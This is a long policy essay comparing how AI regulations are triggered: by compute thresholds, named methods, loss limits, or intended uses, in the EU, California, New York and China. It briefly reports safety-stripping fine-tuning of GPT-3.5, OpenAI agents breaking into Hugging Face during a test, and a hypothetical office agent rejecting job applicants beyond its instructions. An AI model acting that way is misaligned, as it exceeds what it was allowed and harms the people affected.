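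The European Commission's guidelines combine a standard with a number. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models). Officials judge this case by case, but generally presume a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for judgement. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one third, and that most fine-tuning will therefore not make a company a provider.

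For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the fine-tuning threshold is 10^25. If the model has 100 billion parameters, a company would have to fine-tune it on about 17 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A typical commercial job might use 10 million tokens, or 6 × 10^18 operations, which is less than a millionth of the threshold.

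Small modifications can nevertheless change a model's behaviour a great deal. In 2023 researchers from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and found that it would then follow nearly any harmful instruction. On the 100-billion-parameter model, ten passes through ten examples of 100 tokens each would take about 6 × 10^15 operations, less than a billionth of the threshold. Someone who released such a model would have greatly increased its risk while barely changing its generality, and on the FAQ's reading would have no provider duties.

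The rule makes more sense for the ordinary duties than for this case. Someone who fine-tunes a model on ten examples, or even ten million tokens, has very little training to document, and full provider status would be a heavy burden for a startup adapting a model to Estonian tax questions. Fine-tuners also remain subject to the rules on uses, so a supplier that fine-tunes a model to screen résumés still has to meet the high-risk requirements for hiring, however little compute it used.

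The gap therefore mostly concerns catastrophic misuse of models whose parameters anyone can download. The Commission could narrow it without amending the Act, because the underlying standard already mentions systemic risk, and a modification that strips the safeguards from a very capable model would seem to meet that standard. But I doubt this would accomplish much by itself, since people who strip safeguards and post the result anonymously are unlikely to file documentation. Requiring the original developer to test how easily others can remove the model's safeguards would probably do more.

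The line also moves when the original model's training compute is unknown. Developers rarely publish this figure, so a modifier often can't calculate a third of it. In that case the Commission uses a third of 10^25, the Act's threshold for systemic-risk models. For the model in this example, the line drops from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24, so a modifier can face stricter treatment because the original developer didn't disclose its compute.

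### New York's distillation clause

New York tried to cover models that developers derive from larger ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, applied to the most powerful "frontier" models. It defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or models made from them by "knowledge distillation" at a further compute cost above $5 million. *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, a post from when the bill was introduced, called the attention to distillation its biggest difference from earlier bills of this type.

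The $5 million floor was a late addition. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, explained that without the floor, a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models might have come under the act because an intern spent a couple of hundred dollars distilling a large open model.

Even with the clause, a company had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A startup that distilled models for $6 million each would have had to make 17 of them to be covered. The clause would mostly have reached the large developers' own smaller products. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that distillation is routine at these companies and gave Google's Gemini Flash models as an example. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, reported an AI model's estimate that probably no existing distilled model cost enough to count, and that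 about six companies besides the main frontier developers might be making such models by 2029.

The definition covered any "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, which left gaps a developer could have used. The developer could have had the larger model grade the smaller one's answers and trained on the grades, which is reinforcement learning. It could also have distilled into a model of the same size, or argued that the smaller model's capabilities were not similar enough.

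Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the distillation clause. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), they also removed the $100 million cost condition, leaving only the compute threshold. Nobody seems to have given a public reason for dropping distillation in particular. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", but the clause was more likely dropped along with the rest of the bill's original text. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the governor opened negotiations with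 a near-verbatim copy of California's law, which has no such clause, and that legislators then bargained some of their own provisions back in, though not the one on distillation.

Opponents had criticized the clause's general idea. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, warned about obligations on companies "because they build AI derived from frontier models". Matching other states' laws also had its own appeal. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act* that he had once copied a California law on employees' inventions exactly, and that technology companies supported the copy because it created no extra work for them. So the clause's removal is weak evidence that naming distillation was a mistake, and stronger evidence that states easily drop unusual provisions when they want their laws to match.

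As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later adds 6 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.01 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. In the EU, if another company added the same reinforcement learning, it would use about 6% of the original compute, which is too little to make it a provider. Whether New York would cover that company is less clear, because the act applies to a person who has "used" that much computing power, and the second company used only a small part of it.

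Distillation itself no longer counts under New York's act. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, points out that models with identical capabilities may therefore face different rules. From 2028, the new state office that supervises the act must recommend any updates in its annual reports, which gives New York a routine way to reconsider.

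Meanwhile, distillation has returned in federal policy because Congress is worried about who is copying whose work, whereas New York's concern was how dangerous the distilled model might be. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of entities responsible for extracting the capabilities of American models and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the aim but wants changes so that the bill does not discourage legitimate research. This is difficult because a thief and a licensed researcher can run the same training code. They differ in permission, scale and purpose, so a rule needs more than the word "distillation" to distinguish them.

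### China's short rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has named specific kinds of algorithm in its rules more consistently than any Western legislature. It and other ministries have issued a series of short rules, each aimed at a recent product.

| Rule | Issued | In force | What it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | March 2022 | Algorithms that push, rank, search, schedule or generate content |
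| Deep synthesis | November 2022 | January 2023 | "Deep learning, virtual reality" and other methods of synthesising media |
| Generative AI services | July 2023 | August 2023 | Models able to generate text, images, audio or video |
| Labelling of AI content | March 2025 | September 2025 | Content that AI has generated or synthesised |

In December 2025 the regulator published a further draft on chatbots that imitate human personality and companionship.

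The deep synthesis rule is still in force, even though the regulator issued it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and followed it with a rule on generative AI less than eight months later. The older rule already covered software that generates text and simulates conversation. The 2023 rule builds on earlier ones by requiring providers to follow the deep synthesis rule for labelling and the recommendation rule for registering their algorithms. Whatever their faults, these rules are in use, and 302 generative AI services had registered with the national regulator by the end of 2024.

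These rules last partly because their wording is broader than their titles suggest. One rule lists "deep learning, virtual reality" and then adds "and other" methods, while the 2023 rule defines generative AI by what it can produce. The rules also apply mainly to services offered to the public, so coverage depends on both a broad family of techniques and how they are used.

The speed of revision matters at least as much. The regulator published its draft on generative AI in April 2023, took comments for a month, and issued the final version in July. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version requires them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. The EU needed nearly eight years to fix its crop rules. If an agency can rewrite a narrow rule in three months, most of the economic argument against narrow rules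 disappears, because a new version costs little and an outdated one does little damage before it is replaced.

Frequent short rules are therefore workable, at least for an agency with this much power, but that power is also the main objection to them. Ohm wanted narrow surveillance laws so that officials would have to go back to an elected legislature. The Chinese regulator needs only its own approval. Its rules require labels and protect delivery workers from punishing schedules, but they also require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A democracy could give an agency a narrower power to update definitions, checked by a vote or a court, but it would lose some of the speed.

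Another limit of the method for AI safety is that each Chinese rule followed a product that was already causing trouble or attracting a lot of attention. That delay is tolerable for unlabelled deepfakes, which a regulator can act against after the first few thousand, but much less suitable for harms that a society can't let happen even once.

### Retrieval, which almost no rule names

Retrieval is one of the most common ways to build a product on a language model, but no well-known AI statute in the United States or the EU imposes requirements on products because they use it. China's 2021 recommendation rule, which lists "search and filtering" algorithms, may be the closest any binding rule comes to naming it. The Chinese term for retrieval-augmented generation uses the same word for search, but the drafters had search engines in mind.

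Official guidance is only slightly more common. In October 2025 Germany's data protection authorities jointly published guidance devoted to retrieval-augmented generation. It explains that a company can correct or delete a person's details more easily in its document collection than in a model's parameters, but that adding retrieval does not make an unlawfully trained model lawful. The US Copyright Office discussed retrieval in a May 2025 report on AI training, and thought that copying works to produce summaries of them was less likely to count as fair use. Neither document binds a court or is about safety in the sense of preventing accidents or misuse.

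A rule that names training can miss retrieval, in which a model consults a database to answer questions. California's training data law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about the data they used to train their systems, and it defines training to include fine-tuning. A developer that fine-tunes a model on a million medical articles therefore has to describe them, but it apparently would not have to if it put the same articles in a retrieval database, even though users would get answers based on the same material.

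The EU's AI Act handles the same problem better, and without using the word. Its data-quality requirements for high-risk systems cover the data sets used for training, validation and testing, so they would apply to the retail chain's ten years of hiring decisions if an engineer fine-tuned a model on them. If the engineer stored the decisions for retrieval instead, they would probably count as "input data", which the Act defines as data a system receives or acquires and bases its output on. An employer that controls the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty is lighter and falls on the employer rather than the developer, but it would still cover the old decisions.

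### How often a method decides whether a rule applies

Very few AI laws in force apply to someone just because they used a named method. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the EU's rules on systemic risk, start from a compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the main American rules on AI discrimination apply to how people use a system, not how they build it. New York City's hiring law comes closest to being an exception. Arguments against rules that regulate "fine-tuning" or "retrieval" as such are mostly about bills that failed or were never written.

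Rules triggered by something other than a method often still name methods in their individual requirements. For example, the EU's data-quality duty applies in full only to high-risk systems whose developers trained a model with data. Naming a technique makes sense here because a system without a trained model has no training set to check. If engineers stop training models, the duty will lapse, but the other high-risk requirements will still apply.

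This count leans towards famous statutes in large jurisdictions. It misses procurement rules, technical standards and regulators' handbooks, which nobody has catalogued. These are much more likely to name methods because engineers have to follow them. Companies often treat such documents as binding even when they are not, as the chain's regression shows. EU legislators removed the techniques from the definition after more than two years of argument, but the EU's protection for a rejected applicant may still depend on one paragraph about regression that no legislature voted on.

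## Do compute thresholds age better than named methods?

A compute threshold puts a technical measurement into law, but it avoids the dispute that led the EU to drop its list of techniques, because nobody has to decide whether a regression counts as machine learning.

Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest early defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only for general-purpose models. They thought that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

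### Why legislators count operations

Heim and Koessler's main reason was that compute predicted capability. Researchers had found that a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as developers use more compute, a pattern known as a scaling law. Models that predict text better also tend to write better code and solve harder problems. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it.

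Developers can also estimate compute before training starts. An Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI in the early 2020s, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. To reach 10^25 operations, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, even if they always ran at full speed. A developer planning to train on that scale would know it in advance, so a legislature can impose duties that begin before the model exists. A test of the finished model's abilities comes too late to trigger those duties. The company that rents out the chips could also check the developer's figure without seeing the model.

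Heim and Koessler also thought compute was hard to evade. Unlike an engineer who swaps fine-tuning for retrieval, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold would normally end up with a weaker model, so the evasion would lower the risk. They knew that better algorithms would let developers build more capable models with less compute, but they expected this to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually.

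They admitted that developers had no standard way to count operations, but thought this hardly mattered while training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold counting error equals six months of growth.

Even so, they called compute a crude proxy for risk and wanted regulators to use it as a first filter. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which precautions the developer must take.

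### The thresholds in force

| Where | Threshold | What crossing it does | What the developer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 | Creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | Pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work before release meant to improve the model |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | Makes the model a "frontier model" | In California and New York, the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |

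The EU's threshold is more flexible than the American ones because the European Commission can depart from it for individual models. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the models above it. California's definition of a frontier model includes its threshold, so a model that took 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

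Heim and Koessler advised legislators to count only the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They reasoned that later training usually used about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, and that measuring it after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. But they also cited estimates that post-training improvements, including fine-tuning, could raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would.

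Legislators chose to count the later operations, but this captures very little of that gain. Suppose pretraining takes 5 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning adds 14%. The total is 5.7 × 10^25, well short of California's threshold. If the later training is worth even a fivefold increase in compute, the model performs like one that took 2.5 × 10^26 operations.

### How many models will cross the line

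If developers keep using more compute, a fixed threshold will cover more models every year, including many that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will have used more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 operations, the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. In April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2, respectively.

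They reached these figures by projecting the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The forecast is very uncertain, with 61 models by 2030 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle many more models or raise the threshold.

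These numbers probably overstate the problem for regulators. A few companies make most of the largest models, and a company that has written one safety framework can reuse much of it. Kumar and Manning warn that their totals include models that developers might release only in China, which EU law would not cover. But the totals leave out companies that modify someone else's model, some of which would count as providers under the EU's one-third rule.

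Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the technology, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median estimate is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would make a regulator's workload predictable, but the threshold would measure a model's training compute relative to the largest run rather than its danger. If the largest run reached 10^28 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, even if it could still help someone plan a cyberattack. A developer also could not be sure whether its model was covered without knowing the size of its competitors' runs, which they usually keep secret.

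### Capable models below the line

Under-inclusion has turned out to be the more urgent problem. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of them had advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kumar and Manning put Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so most of the 2026 Claude models took less than twice its compute.

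The legal effect depends on two definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A *frontier model* is a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any the developer used to modify an earlier model. A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained or started to train such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on it. Some duties apply only to frontier developers whose revenue is above a set amount.

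Suppose one large company makes four models:

| Model | How the company made it | Operations that count | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A new training run | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| B | A new training run with better methods | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| C | Reinforcement learning applied to B | 8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| D | A new small model trained on A's answers | 4 × 10^25 | Probably not |

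Model A is enough to make the company a frontier developer. But according to National Law Review, a developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. The company must therefore publish reports on A and C but not on B or D, even if B turns out to be better than A at finding security holes. The act's provisions on catastrophic risk also refer mostly to frontier models, so little of the act applies to B even though the company is a frontier developer.

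If the company had made only B and D, it would not be a frontier developer and would not have to publish a safety framework or report incidents under the act. Kaplan's disclosure matters mainly because it shows that such a company could still compete with the best.

Anthropic is probably still covered. Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", and a commenter replying to backslashN guessed that Anthropic's strongest 2026 models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations. Some of Anthropic's other models may cross the threshold too. If Anthropic made a model by continuing to train an earlier one, as with C, California's definition counts the earlier operations too, and it is unclear whether Kaplan's figure does. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its main models anyway, so the public loses little for now, but it would lose much more if a developer published only what the law required.

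The words "intends to use" bring intent into a rule that otherwise depends on a count of operations. A developer that starts a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations is covered from the first day, before it crosses the threshold. This intent is easier to prove than most kinds because planning such a run produces records such as budgets and chip orders.

McCandlish thinks the threshold has already failed once. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 figure alone had left the incident outside regulation. Even with a lower threshold, the break-in might not have been reportable, because it hurt nobody and most of the incidents that California's act made reportable when it passed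 in 2025 involve deaths, injuries or disasters. The month after the break-in, OpenAI, which had opposed the act, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it backed California's bill, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Outsiders cannot check this comparison because other companies keep their figures secret. Still, the proposal would add to Anthropic's own duties, which makes it more credible than a company's usual advice on regulation.

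Cutting a compute threshold tenfold may not keep it useful for long either. Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 6.7 × 10^25 in 2026, 2.2 × 10^25 in 2027 and 7.4 × 10^24 in 2028. It would fall below the higher threshold after one year and below the lower one after three. At that rate, a tenfold cut lasts about two years, because 3 × 3 is roughly 10. Developers who use large amounts of compute to train ordinary models would still cross both thresholds. The same threshold can therefore become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

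It is also harder to notice when a compute threshold is outdated than when a named method is. When employers and regulators disagree about whether a regression is machine learning, the dispute at least shows that the definition is failing, but nobody disputes that 8 × 10^25 is less than 10^26. Judges cannot reinterpret a number the way they could read "similar audio visual materials" to cover streaming. The closest parallel in older law is the 180-day limit on protection for stored email, which stayed precise long after it had stopped measuring anything useful. Heim and Koessler were right that others *could* verify Anthropic's compute figure, but the public learned it only because the company chose to publish it. Otherwise, outsiders would still be overestimating it.

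The disclosure also weakens the forecasts, at least for 10^26. Both relied on a database in which many training compute figures are outsiders' estimates. If those estimates were too high for other companies as well as Anthropic, fewer models have crossed the threshold than the forecasts assumed.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies voluntarily agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not go past each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. These limits would be meant to slow development rather than trigger reports, but they raise the same question about proxies.

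Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The evaluator shows it a passage and records the probability it gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, the loss is 1.39 in natural logarithms. If that probability rises to 1/2, the loss falls to 0.69. Researchers often convert the loss to *perplexity*, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss, which is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

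Unlike compute, loss would have captured improvements in pretraining methods, because a better method lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Kaplan finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, the most important being that loss ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reproduces some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had about 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

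Kaplan also objects that companies can change the measured loss by changing how they organise training or format the test. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the levels. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A compute threshold that counts all training at least does not reward companies for moving compute from one stage of training to another.

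In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagine a company that trains a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite. The model would then pass any limit on how low its loss may go. An auditor would catch this trick, but a company could instead train on slightly odd data that raises the loss in ways that are hard to detect or undo. This reverses Heim and Koessler's argument about evasion, because a developer can raise its model's loss without making the model much weaker.

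Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think that a flawed limit would slow development, and that companies could improve it after agreeing to it. They worry more that companies would keep inventing better training methods while the limit held, and would use them all at once if the limit lapsed or someone stole the methods. They also suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, in which case a limit on loss would come too late.

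Kaplan would prefer to track several things together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure and companies learn them later than they learn compute, which is why Heim and Koessler chose compute. Anthropic might gain from opposing a limit on loss if its advantage lies in reinforcement learning, but the OpenAI figures still make Kaplan's first objection persuasive.

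### Who can move the number

Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply that the critics expect too much of a first filter, which can be useful even if it flags some harmless models. When California's legislature passed the act, it also stated that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Heim and Koessler add that a threshold shouldn't always fall as methods improve. Regulators can reasonably raise it if models at that level turn out to be fairly harmless, or if society gets better at defending against them.

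The defense of compute thresholds as filters is only half convincing. A threshold that covers too many models creates some paperwork, and later tests can correct the error, but nobody tests the models it excludes. The EU addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. The American laws built around a single number are weaker because they lack such a power.

A numerical threshold is also easy to amend, in principle. The Commission can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. In California, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with a yearly report of recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Only the legislature can act on those recommendations.

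In writing that report, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does better than capability tests on all three, so the department will probably keep it as the measure and, if it recommends any change, recommend a lower figure.

No legislature or regulator appears to have moved any of the thresholds now in force. New York rewrote most of its act before the law took effect but kept the threshold at 10^26 operations. Two earlier American thresholds disappeared for political reasons. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and in 2025 the Commerce Department abandoned an export rule that used the same figure.

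California may be the first to change. The governor's office published recommendations in November 2026, and its *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. If the legislature took "all" literally, those standards would not depend on a compute threshold.

The first report on the definitions is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If methods improved at the rate assumed earlier, the model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would need less than 10^25 in 2028, so developers could build it without reaching a threshold lowered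 to 10^25.

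## Do rules based on uses work for general-purpose AI?

Rules based on uses don't become outdated when engineers learn to train models with less compute, because they cover a use such as hiring however much compute the model took. But someone has to decide what a system is for, which is difficult when the same chatbot can rank job applicants and write birthday poems. The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI by use, and the Commission designed its main mechanism before such chatbots were common.

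### From a stated purpose to a set of duties

Suppose a software vendor wants to sell the retail chain a ready-made résumé ranker. The vendor is the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market, and the chain is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The vendor first has to state what the product is for. Under the Act, the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. Even with these documents, proving what a provider promoted can be difficult.

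The vendor then compares that purpose with two lists. Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates, and AI in these products is high-risk if the product needs an outside inspection. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Filtering and ranking job applicants is one of those uses, so the résumé ranker is high-risk whatever technique it uses, as long as it counts as AI.

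A provider may classify a system listed in Annex III as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human's assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it, but a national authority can overrule it. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify for this exemption, so most résumé rankers remain high-risk.

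The vendor of a system classified as high-risk has duties that start before the first sale. It must manage risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements.

Changes to an assessed AI tool can require a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), part of a series supported by members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later feeds the tool attendance and performance records to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes probably make it a new system in law. The answer is less clear if the department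 only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings, or starts using the tool for every job the company advertises. Even so, an inspector can compare the altered tool with the one the vendor assessed. Inspectors usually can't do this with a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody has assessed it for any high-risk use.

### A chatbot in the HR department

The chain could skip the specialist vendor and license a general chatbot, then write a program that sends it a job description and résumés and gets back a ranked shortlist. This gives the chatbot a purpose on the list without altering it. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the provider's duties.

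The chatbot's maker stops being the provider of that particular system, but it normally has to help the chain by supplying enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. It does not have these duties if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

So by clearly forbidding a use, the maker can leave the chain with most of the work. The chain can test the chatbot's behaviour, for instance by submitting identical résumés under men's and women's names, but it can't inspect the maker's training data. Another paragraph of the article requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access it needs. It is unclear how this fits with the opt-out, since a supplier that has forbidden a use is unlikely to sign a contract to support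 it.

CERRE considers a more ordinary case, in which a company gives every employee a general assistant. Recruiters still rank applicants, but they use the assistant to summarise résumés and sometimes to compare candidates' skills. Suppose a recruiter has 400 résumés and reads only the summaries. If the assistant tends to leave out part-time management jobs, it could disadvantage mothers as much as a ranking program would, though it never ranks anyone. If the law treats this as a high-risk use, a great many offices become providers of high-risk systems, but if it doesn't, an employer can get much of the effect of a ranking tool without the duties that apply to one.

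Lawyers also disagree about whether the chatbot was high-risk before the chain began using it. DLA Piper (2026) advises that the user, not the maker, defines the intended purpose of tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, because the user decides on the specific use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), however, high-risk uses become part of a system's intended purpose if its maker presents it as suitable for nearly everything and doesn't consistently exclude them. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the maker's own examples show recruiters screening applicants.

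The Commission's reading fits the Act's definition better, since the definition refers to what the provider specifies. Taken literally, though, it would make a careless chatbot company responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements in hiring, exam marking and policing all at once. Most makers will presumably respond by excluding those uses in all their documents, and they lose little by doing so unless they want to sell to recruiters. A clear exclusion would also free them from having to help a customer who ignores it. The draft is not binding, but if the final version keeps this approach, it may encourage makers to write better exclusions more than to build safer systems.

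AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps on their own, make the mechanism even harder to apply. For example, a manager might tell an office agent to clear the recruitment inbox, and the agent might decide to send rejections to the applicants it considers weakest, even though the maker excluded hiring as a use and the manager only wanted a tidy inbox. CERRE concludes that Article 25 suits deliberate choices about deployment and works badly when a system's purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

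### The listed uses come last

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties |
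| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one in August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management.

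The rules on uses, which were in the original proposal, will therefore start more than two years after the rules on general-purpose models, which legislators added late. Basing rules on uses is only partly responsible for the delay, since standards bodies also had to turn words such as "appropriate" accuracy into something engineers can test. But they had to do this in fields as different as exam marking and border control, because a law that covers many uses needs somebody to work out what safety means in each of them.

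### Why regulate uses at all?

Supporters of use-based rules often compare AI to older technologies. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) points out that people who injure others with a hammer are liable, but no special rules govern how hammers are made. American lawmakers also put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, and instead held websites and users responsible for what they did with them. Perault argues that enforcing existing fraud law directly protects victims of fraud, while rules about how engineers build models do not, and that such rules would favour large companies that can afford the lawyers. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups these rules would burden.

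The hammer example favors rules based on use, but governments do regulate the design of aircraft, medicines and cars, because a pilot or a patient can't correct a fault that the manufacturer built in. Railways are a better example for use-based rules. Brian Williamson, a telecoms consultant writing for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that regulators dealt with particular problems such as rail safety instead of trying to control steam engines in general. Those rules stayed relevant when railways moved to diesel and electric trains. Williamson wants rules to apply whether or not anyone uses AI, so a state worried about mass surveillance would pass a surveillance law.

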